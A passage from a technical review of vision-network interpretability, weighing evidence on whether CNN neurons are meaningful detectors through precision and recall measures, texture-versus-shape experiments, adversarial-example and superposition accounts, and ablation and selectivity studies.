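In fc7, 1,487 neurons had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. One reason for the gap is that a neuron can have the maximum CCMAS of 1 if it fires for a single image of a butterfly and nothing else. No neuron perfectly separated a category from all other images. When Gale and colleagues set the threshold high enough to exclude every image from other categories, the best neuron detected only 8% of the images in its category, monarch butterflies.

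The precision and recall of neuron 1199 in fc6 as a monarch butterfly detector depend heavily on the threshold. Of the 60 images that activate the neuron most strongly, 59 show monarchs, so its precision is 98%. But the data set contains 1,241 monarchs, so recall at this threshold is only 5%, and 72 of them do not activate the neuron at all. Informedness peaks at 0.82, which would fit, for example, a recall of 94% with 12% of other images also above the threshold. The second column of the table uses these two assumed percentages.

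| | 60 strongest images | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Monarchs above the threshold | 59 | about 1,170 |
| Other images above the threshold | 1 | about 86,400 |
| Precision | 98% | 1.3% |
| Recall | 5% | 94% |

Monarchs make up only 0.17% of the photographs, so even a small share of the other images greatly outnumbers them. Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above the lower threshold are false alarms, close to the result in the table. They call this the "false-alarm rate", but the term more often refers to the share of non-monarch images that pass the threshold, which is 12% in the example. A reader who confused the two might conclude that the neuron fires for nearly everything.

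Both camps can be right about this neuron because they use different standards for a detector. When it fires very strongly, the image almost certainly shows a monarch, which would make it a detector by the 2014 standard. But no threshold picks out most of the monarchs without also picking out far more images of other things. Gale and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of standard is "a terminological point". They suggest that a detector might reasonably need a threshold with more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms.

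To meet that standard, a monarch detector would need at least 621 hits and fewer false alarms than hits. Even one that found every monarch would have to fire for fewer than two in a thousand of the other photographs. The network's final answer needs to be this reliable, but a neuron in a middle layer doesn't, because later layers can combine many imperfect signals. If five neurons each fired for 94% of monarchs and 12% of other images, and their mistakes were independent, all five would fire together for 73% of monarchs and only about 18 of the 720,000 other photographs. Real neurons share many of their mistakes, so the gain would be smaller, but a neuron can still provide useful evidence without meeting Gale and colleagues' standard.

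Another test examined neurons that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors in InceptionV1 and another classifier, VGG-16. It used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which came from the three bus categories. For each neuron, fewer than 60 of the 100 images that excited it most were of buses. The neuron with the highest bus score in an ImageNet-trained InceptionV1 had no buses among its top 100, although bus images excited it on average about three times as strongly as other images.

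This is a serious problem for the label, because a bus detector might miss some buses but should not respond more strongly to a hundred other photographs than to any bus. Some of those photographs may show a bus in the background, since ImageNet labels only one object per photograph, but it is unlikely that all hundred do. The best neuron had 58 buses in its top 100, nearly 200 times the number expected by chance.

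Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) give a more favourable example in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. Neuron 150 in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained VGG-16 scores 0.09 for airplanes. The network had not been trained on ImageNet, but a threshold on this neuron's activation separated ImageNet's two airplane categories from all the others with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, the average of the share of airplanes accepted and the share of other images rejected.

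The same neuron would probably fail Gale and colleagues' standard. If it accepts 85.6% of airplanes and rejects 85.6% of other images, a set of 200 airplanes and 99,800 other images gives 171 hits and about 14,400 false alarms, so almost 99% of the images it accepts are not airplanes. Balanced accuracy does not reflect this because it gives the two groups equal weight regardless of size. The result still shows that the neuron learned something about airplanes that carries over to a new collection of photographs.

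Gale and colleagues suggest that the butterfly neuron responds to an unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other categories. They interpret the results of *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) similarly, because silencing a neuron could harm recognition of one category most even if the neuron detected only a feature associated with that category. If the butterfly neuron's feature were an orange-and-black pattern, for example, it would be meaningful by the definition in *Zoom In*, although "butterfly detector" would be the wrong name for the neuron. But until someone identifies the feature and tests it, the neuron is poor evidence that networks consist of meaningful features.

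Using ImageNet categories also limits what the measures can show. A perfect detector of dog heads would fire for about a hundred breeds, so its precision for any one breed would be around 1%. A curve detector would score even lower, since no category consists of curves. Gale and colleagues' results are therefore strong evidence against neurons that each detect one ImageNet category, but weak evidence against neurons that detect parts or shapes.

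### What people see in the visualizations

Gale and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise objects in images optimised to excite AlexNet's neurons. They used a second network to make the images look realistic and showed volunteers a panel of 100 images for each neuron. The volunteers said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, named it.

| Layer | Share of "yes" answers | Neurons with at least 80% "yes" answers |
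|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 21.7% | 4.3% |
| fc6 | 21.0% | 3.1% |
| Output layer | 71.2% | 59.3% |

These figures don't necessarily contradict the 194 out of 256 neurons that raters could describe in the earlier study, because the tasks were different. The earlier raters looked at real photographs from a scene-trained network and could name any theme. Gale and colleagues' volunteers looked at generated images from an ImageNet network and were told to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture. Their answers therefore show that few neurons produce pictures of recognisable objects, but give little indication of how many neurons are meaningful.

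The output layer gives a rough estimate of how many object neurons the test misses, because training forces each neuron there to stand for one category. Only 59.3% of these neurons produced images in which at least 80% of volunteers saw an object, so the test could have missed some object neurons in the hidden layers too. It is unlikely to have missed most of them, because the gap between 59.3% and 4.3% is so large.

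### Neurons for drawings and written words

Later work found neurons with more abstract responses. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) examined CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions. One of its neurons responds to photographs of spiders, images of the word "spider", and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, whether drawn or in costume. The researchers called such neurons multimodal because they respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing.

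A single texture or outline can't explain these responses, since a photograph of a spider and the printed word "spider" have almost no visual pattern in common. The neuron must combine several detectors, much as the dog-head neuron combines two directions. The name "Spider-Man neuron" would fail Gale and colleagues' test, because ordinary spiders would count as false alarms. A broader name, such as "things associated with spiders", would turn many of those false alarms into hits, but it would also cover many more images that the neuron might miss. Anyone who broadens a name to improve precision therefore has to measure recall again.

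Goh and colleagues did part of this check for a neuron that responds to Donald Trump. They labelled images from different levels of activation and found that pictures of Trump himself dominated the strongest responses, while weaker ones included his political associates and symbols of his campaign. This is much more informative than a set of top images, but the images were still chosen by how strongly they activated the neuron. To find what the neuron misses, researchers would have to start from a collection of pictures of Trump and count how many fail to activate it.

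Lad and colleagues' 2026 experiment on monkey neurons has a similar gap, because it counted only the best generated image for each neuron. Researchers could measure recall by collecting photographs that fit each description, without looking at the model's predictions, and recording how many excite the neuron.

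## Texture, local patches and imperceptible patterns as rival explanations

The best-known experimental evidence against nameable features comes from testing whole networks rather than single neurons. Researchers altered images so that shape and texture disagreed, or so that only patterns invisible to people changed, and recorded how networks labelled them. These experiments test what a network bases its answer on, but they are weaker evidence about which features it computes, because a network can contain curve detectors and still classify photographs mainly by texture.

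Suppose a network scores each category by adding up two kinds of evidence:

score = 1 × (shape evidence) + 3 × (texture evidence)

Suppose an image has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and each cue supplies 2 units of evidence. If the network gives texture three times the weight of shape, "cat" scores 2 and "elephant" scores 6. The network classifies the image as an elephant, although its neurons for cat shapes fired as strongly as they would for a real cat. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) use the term "latency problem" for the possibility that a network may hold information about shape that other cues overshadow in its answer.

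### Cats with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 images using style transfer, which redraws one image with the surface appearance of another. The objects and textures came from 16 categories, such as cat, car and bottle, and all four networks in the study had classified the original images correctly. Human participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture.

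| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet in the table), the design in which the OpenAI group studied curve detectors, favoured texture by more than two to one.

The percentages exclude every answer that matched neither the shape nor the texture. If a network named the shape for 200 of the 1,280 images, the texture for 440 and something else for 640, its shape score would be 31%. Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

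Their definition of texture is also broad. It covers any region whose statistics stay the same from place to place, so a picture of many bottles side by side counts as "bottle texture". A neuron that detects the neck of a bottle would respond to that texture, and so might a curve detector. An answer that counts as texture in this experiment can therefore depend on detecting small shapes.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the preference for texture was built into the networks by redrawing all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, texture no longer indicates the category. A ResNet-50 trained on it chose shape over texture in 81% of the conflicts, up from 22%. The architecture can therefore use shape, but training on ordinary ImageNet does little to favor it.

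Baker and colleagues ran a similar test with a less lopsided result. They filled each of 40 silhouettes with the texture of a different object, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball, and showed them to VGG-19. The network's first choice matched the shape for five images and the texture for four. It gave the shape a higher probability than the texture for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only three of the 20 animals. It classified an airplane with an otter's fur as "hatchet", which matches neither the shape nor the texture. The two studies' results may differ because Geirhos and colleagues' method also spread the texture over the background.

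### How much small patches can explain

A more radical possibility is that a network needs no large shapes at all. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a classifier called BagNet to test how far small patches suffice. They took ResNet-50 and replaced most of its three-by-three filters with one-by-one filters, which stops the receptive field from growing. The network scores every small patch separately for every category and averages the scores:

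score(c) = (1/N) Σ s_c(p)

Here s_c(p) is the evidence for category c in patch p, and N is the number of patches. Since the formula ignores where the patches are, a photograph of five loose wheels would give more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a whole bicycle.

BagNet ranked the correct category among its top five for 80.5% of photographs when it used patches of 17 by 17 pixels from images of 224 by 224, about the same as AlexNet. It reached 87.6% with patches of 33 by 33 pixels, compared with the 92.9% that Geirhos and colleagues report for an ordinary ResNet-50. A network can therefore solve most of ImageNet without using information about how the parts of an object fit together.

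Brendel and Bethge also looked for signs that ordinary classifiers add up evidence from small patches, since a task can allow this strategy without every network using it. They scrambled photographs with an algorithm that keeps the local statistics but destroys the overall layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the scrambled images very hard to recognize. They also masked patches one at a time and then all together. In a network that only adds up patches, the separate effects sum to the joint effect. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for patches more than 30 pixels apart, but less so for deeper and more accurate networks. The scrambling algorithm does not work on ResNet or DenseNet, so the evidence is strongest for VGG-16.

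Brendel and Bethge's examples suggest that people can name local features. BagNet recognised flamingos by their beaks and grooms by the place where a suit meets the neck. It often recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. Fingers are a poor way to detect fish, but they are still a meaningful feature. Small patches can also contain recognisable curves. A 33-pixel stretch of an arc with a radius of 60 pixels turns through about 32 degrees, enough to distinguish it from a straight line. But BagNet's patches are too small for a unit like InceptionV1's car detector, which requires windows above wheels across a whole car.

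### Scrambled parts and jagged edges

Baker and colleagues tested more directly whether networks use the overall shape of an object. VGG-19's first choice was wrong for all 20 photographs of glass figurines and for all 40 outline drawings, which people named easily. It did better with black silhouettes on white, and its five best guesses included the correct name for 20 out of 40. An earlier study by Kubilius and colleagues found a roughly similar accuracy of about 40%, according to *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*. But when the silhouettes were white on black, VGG-19 recognised only seven. The shapes were identical, so surface colour must have influenced the answer.

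They then took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised and made two altered versions of each. One rearranged the parts but kept most of the local outline. The other kept the parts in place but gave the outline small, saw-like teeth.

| | Parts rearranged | Jagged outline |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, correct name in its five best guesses | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| People, after one second of viewing | 23% | 92% |

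Baker and colleagues concluded that the network has access to local pieces of contour but not to the global shape. The test used only six images, and rearranging the parts did have some effect, since the average probability of the correct name was 2.26 times higher for the intact silhouettes. The difference between the network and people is still very large.

This result is almost evidence for curve detectors. Adding teeth to a smooth outline replaces one long arc with many short edges at the wrong orientations, which should stop a curve detector from firing, especially since even small changes can disrupt these neurons. Moving a whole piece of outline elsewhere leaves its arcs intact. A classifier that counted curves and ignored their arrangement would therefore behave much as VGG-19 did. The result is stronger evidence against neurons for whole objects, but it can't rule them out because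 of the latency problem.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the conflict images were misleading. The texture in those images still contained colour and pieces of shape, and it also covered the background, which favours networks that add up evidence across the whole image. Participants clicked on icons that were silhouettes, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape. A network may also prefer the more conspicuous of two conflicting cues without depending on it in ordinary photographs.

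They instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They took 50 photographs from each of 16 categories and made four altered versions of each photograph. Two versions disrupted shape by cutting the image into a grid of three by three or six by six tiles and shuffling them. The third weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and the fourth removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. Twenty people and twelve networks classified the photographs, and the people chose from written names instead of icons. The table lists accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

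| | Large tiles shuffled | Small tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP (transformer version) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

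The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed, but only 28% when small tiles of the image were rearranged. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and that better training reduces this dependence. CLIP, which learned from captions, came closest to people.

The title claims more than the experiment supports, because the treatments differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling small tiles left about 18% of the shape. A network that depended equally on both cues would therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffling. The researchers acknowledge that their filters reduce a cue without eliminating it, and that shuffling creates artificial block edges. Comparing people and networks on the same treatment is safer. When texture was smoothed,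 people lost 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost 20%, so this network does rely on texture more than people do.

The result is also compatible with patch-based classification. Each small tile is about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2% of the possible 33-pixel patches lie entirely inside one tile. Shuffling the tiles would disrupt nearly all of the patches that a 33-pixel BagNet uses. What Burgert and colleagues call local shape overlaps with what Geirhos and colleagues counted as texture and what Brendel and Bethge called local features. All three groups agree that ImageNet classifiers of that period relied heavily on small-scale structure and less on overall shape than people do.

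How heavily a network relies on texture depends on its training and its task. Burgert and colleagues cite work by Hermann and colleagues that traces texture bias mainly to training objectives and to how engineers alter the training images. In Burgert and colleagues' own experiments, the same ResNet-50 design depended most on colour for medical images, and its reliance on texture was strongest for satellite and aerial images, where fields and housing estates look like textures. They also cite studies in which deeper layers carried information about shape that the classifier did not consistently use, which is evidence of the latency problem from inside the network.

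### A texture detector or a dog detector

Fur, eyes and snouts nearly always appear together in photographs of dogs, so only images that show some of these features without the others can distinguish a fur detector from a dog detector. The table gives the expected responses of three idealised neurons.

| Image | Fur detector | Detector for separate eyes and snouts | Dog-head detector |
|---|---|---|---|
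| Ordinary dog | high | high | high |
| Close-up of fur | high | low | low |
| Dog with its eyes and snout moved apart | high | high | low |
| Dog redrawn with elephant skin | low | high | high |

Geirhos et al., Baker et al. and Burgert et al. made similar images but scored only the networks' final answers. Recording InceptionV1's dog-head neuron on the same images would test the neuron itself. If it fired for the dog with elephant skin but not for the rearranged face, texture could not explain its response, whatever answer the network gave.

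A high response in such a test is more informative than a low one. Networks often fail on images unlike those they were trained on, so a neuron might not respond to a dog with elephant skin because the lower layers respond abnormally to the whole image. A neuron may also respond to both texture and the arrangement of parts, in which case calling it either a texture detector or a dog detector would leave out a large part of what it does. For example, a neuron that adds 2 units for fur and 3 for the correct arrangement would give 5 for an ordinary dog, 2 for a close-up of fur and 3 for a dog with elephant skin.

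### Filtered photographs

People can see texture and local shape, but Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, suspected that networks depend on statistical properties of photographs that matter little to human recognition. A calculation called the Fourier transform separates an image into waves of different widths and directions. Jo and Bengio removed some of these waves and recombined the rest. Their radial filter removed the finest waves, which blurs the image slightly, and their random filter removed about a tenth of the waves, the same ones in every image.

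They trained networks on one version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and tested them on all versions. The table lists the error rates of a 200-layer network.

| Training images | Unfiltered test | Radial filter test | Random filter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Radial filter | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Random filter | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
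| All three | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

The largest gap between two test sets was 28 percentage points, and a network with 92 layers had nearly the same gap. On pictures of house numbers, the gaps were at most 8 points. Jo and Bengio took these results as evidence that networks learn surface regularities instead of abstract concepts. Training on all three versions of the images almost closed the gap, but they doubted that this taught the network anything more abstract, since a different filter might produce a new gap.

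The argument assumes that the filters barely affect how well people recognize the images. Jo and Bengio supported this with sample images but did not measure human accuracy. Even in the first row, the network classified 77% of the blurred images correctly, when guessing would give 10%.

A network made entirely of nameable detectors could also fail this test, because a feature can be both a surface regularity and meaningful. Gabor filters in the first layer respond to stripes of a particular width, so removing the finest waves removes some of their input and changes the values that every later neuron receives. The high-low frequency detectors are an even clearer case, because what they detect is easy to put into words, but blurring the finely detailed side would stop them from firing.

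### Changes that people cannot see

The most direct challenge came from adversarial examples. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the tiny changes that fool a network are not meaningless noise. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. For two categories with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

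E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst small change δ that the rules allow:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose one feature has an average agreement of 0.9, and an attacker can lower it by 0.2. The feature is still useful at 0.7. A second feature has an average agreement of 0.5, but an attacker can lower it by 1.5, to −1.0. This feature helps on ordinary photographs but points to the wrong category under attack. Ilyas and colleagues call features like the second non-robust and claim that standard networks rely on many of them.

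To test the claim, they imperceptibly altered a photograph of, say, a dog until a trained network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did this for a whole training set, so nearly every label looked wrong to a person. Then they trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
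|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new label fixed for each category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the training set for the last row, every dog might carry the label "cat", so a network that learned the visible features of dogs would call ordinary dogs cats and score close to zero. The trained network scored 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing, so the invisible changes must have contained information that also occurs in real photographs of cats.

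Two results cited by Ilyas and colleagues narrow the conclusion. Gabriel Goh found that a small part of the accuracy with random labels could come from visible features that leaked into the altered images. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could learn nothing useful, so non-robust features are not the only source of vulnerability.

There is also some doubt that these patterns are entirely invisible. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed the labels that computers would give to adversarial images and did much better than chance on most of them. This result may not apply to Ilyas and colleagues' training images, which look almost identical to the originals.

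Ilyas and colleagues concluded that no explanation of a network can be both faithful to it and meaningful to people as long as the network relies on non-robust features. If they are right, the wider claim in *Zoom In* fails. But they identified these features as functions of the image and did not locate them in any neuron or direction. An imperceptible change to the image might slightly shift the activations of hundreds of ordinary curve, fur and eye neurons, and together these shifts could change the network's answer.

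Anyone who gives this reply has to explain why the new network learned something useful. Goh had pointed out that a useful but fragile feature could be a mixture of a robust useful feature and a fragile useless one. Ilyas and colleagues answer that a network trained on such mixtures would not have generalised to ordinary photographs. If an attack only exploited a quirk in the first network's curve detectors, the new network would have learned the quirk and done badly on those photographs.

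### Interference between ordinary features

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer an explanation that might preserve nameable features. It depends on superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons by spreading each over several of them. Features stored this way overlap, so activating one also slightly activates others. If an attacker raises feature i by δ_i, and its overlap with a target feature is ε_i, the target receives a false signal of

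Σ δ_i ε_i

Suppose a cat feature overlaps with 100 other features by 0.1 each. An ordinary photograph of a car activates three of them at a strength of 1, which sends a false signal of 0.3 to the cat feature. A bias of −0.5 suppresses it. An attacker who raises the activation of all 100 by 0.1 produces a signal of 1.0, which overcomes the bias. The change to the image would look like noise because the 100 features have nothing in common except their overlap with the cat feature.

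The idea that superposition contributes to adversarial vulnerability goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which found that small artificial networks became more vulnerable as they stored more features per dimension. The paper did not speculate about how much superposition contributes in practice, because there were already good explanations without it. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links the two, with evidence from toy models and public image collections.

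Gorton and Lewis trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. Rarer features led to more superposition, and vulnerability to attack generally rose with superposition, apart from a dip where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. They then trained new toy networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs, which is called adversarial training. These networks used less superposition. In the one pair they compared in detail, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one.

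The evidence from real classifiers is less direct, since nobody can count the true features of a ResNet. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which should have more trouble reconstructing a layer's activity when it contains more superposition. The autoencoders reconstructed ResNet18's activity more accurately when the network had been adversarially trained. Gorton and Lewis could think of no cause other than reduced superposition, but adversarial training might also simplify the activity in ways that help an autoencoder regardless of how the features overlap. They also could not change superposition in a real network to see how this affected robustness. Their experiments support superposition as one cause of adversarial examples, and Gorton and Lewis suggest that it may be the main one.

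On the superposition account, Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled images taught a new network something useful because the attacks contained faint combinations of features that the first network used. Those features could be as ordinary as ears and fur, even though nobody could see the combination. But the combinations that interfere in one network must also be informative to a separately trained network. Ilyas and colleagues found some agreement of this kind when they trained five network designs on images altered to fool a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images. They attribute the agreement to fragile patterns in the photographs. Superposition would explain it equally well only if separately trained networks overlap their features in similar ways.

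## Whether interpretable neurons matter to what the network does

Altering photographs can reveal which cues a network relies on, but not which neurons represent them. Researchers can look for those neurons through ablation, which means silencing part of the network. They usually set a neuron's activation to zero for every image and every position, leave the rest of the network unchanged, and measure how many unaltered photographs the network still classifies correctly.

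*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) also reports that fixing neurons at their average activation did more damage than fixing them at zero. This is probably partly because zero is an ordinary value for a neuron after ReLU. The curve detector 3b:379 outputs zero for about nine patches in ten, so later layers receive zero whenever there is no suitable curve. Fixing the neuron at its average would be like showing those layers a faint curve at every position, which doesn't occur in photographs.

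### Selective neurons and average accuracy

Morcos and colleagues first compared networks that had learned general patterns with networks that had only memorised their training images. To force a network to memorise, they shuffled some or all of the labels. They then silenced more and more neurons in random order and recorded how quickly accuracy on the training images fell. Accuracy fell faster in the networks trained on shuffled labels. Memorising thousands of arbitrary labels presumably takes up more of a network's capacity, so a randomly chosen neuron is more likely to be needed.

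The effect also appeared when Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on the original, unshuffled CIFAR-10 labels. The five networks that were most accurate on new images withstood ablation better than the five that were least accurate. Networks that generalise well thus seem to depend less on any one neuron. Their neurons could still be meaningful, since a network with several detectors for each nameable feature would also withstand the loss of one.

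A more direct challenge came from the class selectivity index, which is the same as Gale and colleagues' CCMAS for the category that excites a neuron most:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation for that category, and μ_rest is its average for all other categories. For a convolutional neuron, the averages also run over all positions in the image. A neuron that averages 9 for buses and 1 for everything else scores 0.8, and a neuron with the same average for every category scores 0.

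If a network depended mainly on its selective neurons, silencing them should reduce its performance the most. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, Morcos and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.095) between a neuron's selectivity and the harm done by silencing it. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so silencing more selective neurons tended to do less harm. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, selective neurons again mattered no more than the others. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective neurons might even be harmful to the network, and that interpreting a network through such neurons, or through images optimised to excite single neurons, might mislead researchers.

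Nearly all of the negative correlation on CIFAR-10 came from the early layers. This is roughly what one would expect if these layers detect edges and simple shapes. An edge detector helps with every category, so it has low class selectivity, but removing it hurts the whole network's performance.

### Damage to a single category

Average accuracy can also hide severe damage to one category. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, several of the researchers who developed Network Dissection silenced neurons one at a time and measured the effect on each category. One neuron in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet responded to beds. Silencing that neuron lowered accuracy across 365 scene categories only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points in one of 365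 categories lowers the average by 0.06 points.

Silencing a neuron that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfall scenes by 50 points. For more than half of the layer's neurons, silencing the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one kind of scene by over 10 points. Some of this could be chance, since the largest drop among 365 categories, with 200 test images each, will look big even if the neuron does nothing special. The researchers therefore also silenced random directions, each a mixture of the layer's neurons. This lowered accuracy on the worst-affected category by less than silencing a single neuron did, so chance can't explain the whole effect.

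The study confirmed that a neuron's selectivity predicts overall damage poorly, but found that it predicts damage to the worst-hit category well. The overlap between a neuron's activity and labelled concepts was also informative. Using only this overlap, a simple statistical model correctly predicted which kind of scene would suffer most for 39% of neurons in networks it had not been fitted to, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise reports that some neurons matter to most categories, some to particular ones and some to none.

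Bau and colleagues extended the experiment to groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained VGG-16, which has 512 neurons. For each kind of scene, they ranked the neurons by how much removing each one alone damaged the network's recognition of that scene. They ranked the neurons on training images and used separate images to measure the effect of removing groups, so a neuron that ranked high by luck would not inflate the result. For ski resorts, the four most important neurons responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

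| Neurons removed | Ski resorts against other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 kinds of scene (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The middle column gives balanced accuracy, which makes the damage look smaller than it is. If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, and 53.5% means it recognises only 7%. Results were similar for the other kinds of scene. Removing the 20 most important neurons for a scene left an average balanced accuracy of 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by an average of 3.6 points.

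These experiments establish that particular neurons matter to the network's recognition of particular scenes, but they can't confirm that the neurons are named correctly, and Gale and colleagues' objection still applies. Bau and colleagues offer some reason to think that nameable neurons are important. Neurons that ranked among the four most important for many kinds of scene matched labelled concepts more closely than neurons that ranked there for one kind or none.

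They also intervened on networks that generate pictures. In a generator of outdoor church scenes, removing 20 neurons associated with trees eliminated more than half of the tree area and left other objects intact. Activating 20 neurons associated with doors added doors to buildings, such as in place of a window, but not in the sky. Neurons in a generator help draw objects rather than detect them, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about classifiers. Still, it links the neurons to the named objects more closely than a fall in accuracy does, because trees disappear from the picture.

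### Training a network to be less selective

Ablation removes a neuron from a network that developed with it in place. It can't reveal whether a network needed to learn selective neurons at all. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, addressed this by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification loss − α × (mean class selectivity)

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks at each setting. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, setting α to −1 lowered the mean selectivity of an 18-layer network from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised its accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. Accuracy fell below that level only with stronger penalties. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer network lost about 2 percentage points of accuracy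 when selectivity fell by a factor of 20.

Rewarding selectivity was much worse. Even the smallest reward reduced accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, and at α = 5 accuracy was only about 25%. The amount of selectivity that networks learn by themselves therefore seems to be close to the most they can have without losing accuracy.

The penalty applies to single neurons, so the selectivity might have moved into directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the directions with the highest class selectivity and found that this maximum also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. A network probably can't avoid separating the categories that close to its output.

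Selectivity may have other uses. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity is important for learning in the first few passes through the training data. It also cites a follow-up by Leavitt and Morcos in which more selective networks were more robust to adversarial attacks but less robust to natural disturbances of the image.

This is stronger evidence than ablation that networks can classify photographs without high class selectivity. It is much weaker evidence that they can do so without meaningful features, because a network with low class selectivity could still consist of detectors for curves, wheels and fur, if each was useful for many categories. The penalty might even push a network towards such detectors and away from ones for buses or butterflies, though Leavitt and Morcos measured selectivity only for classes.

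### Why a useful neuron can seem unimportant

DeepMind, where Morcos and colleagues worked, asked in its announcement of their 2018 study whether more easily interpretable neurons are also more important (DeepMind, 2018). The study measured how selective neurons are for classes, which is different from how interpretable they are. For example, a perfect curve detector might have an average activation of 1.2 for clocks, which contain many curves, and 1.0 for everything else. Its class selectivity would be 0.2 divided by 2.2, or about 0.09, even though the word "curves" describes what it detects.

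The next table uses invented numbers to compare this neuron with the bus neuron in a network that sorts photographs into 100 categories.

| | Bus neuron | Curve neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity | 0.8 | 0.09 |
| Loss of accuracy when silenced | 30 points in 1 category | 2 points in each of 50 categories |
| Fall in average accuracy | 0.3 points | 1 point |

Here the more selective neuron matters less on average, as in the CIFAR-10 networks, even though both neurons are meaningful. But it matters more when categories are considered one at a time, because the largest loss in any category is 30 points for the bus neuron and 2 for the curve neuron. The 2018 results can therefore all be correct. Morcos and colleagues warned that they had not measured selectivity for features and that their findings might not apply to it.

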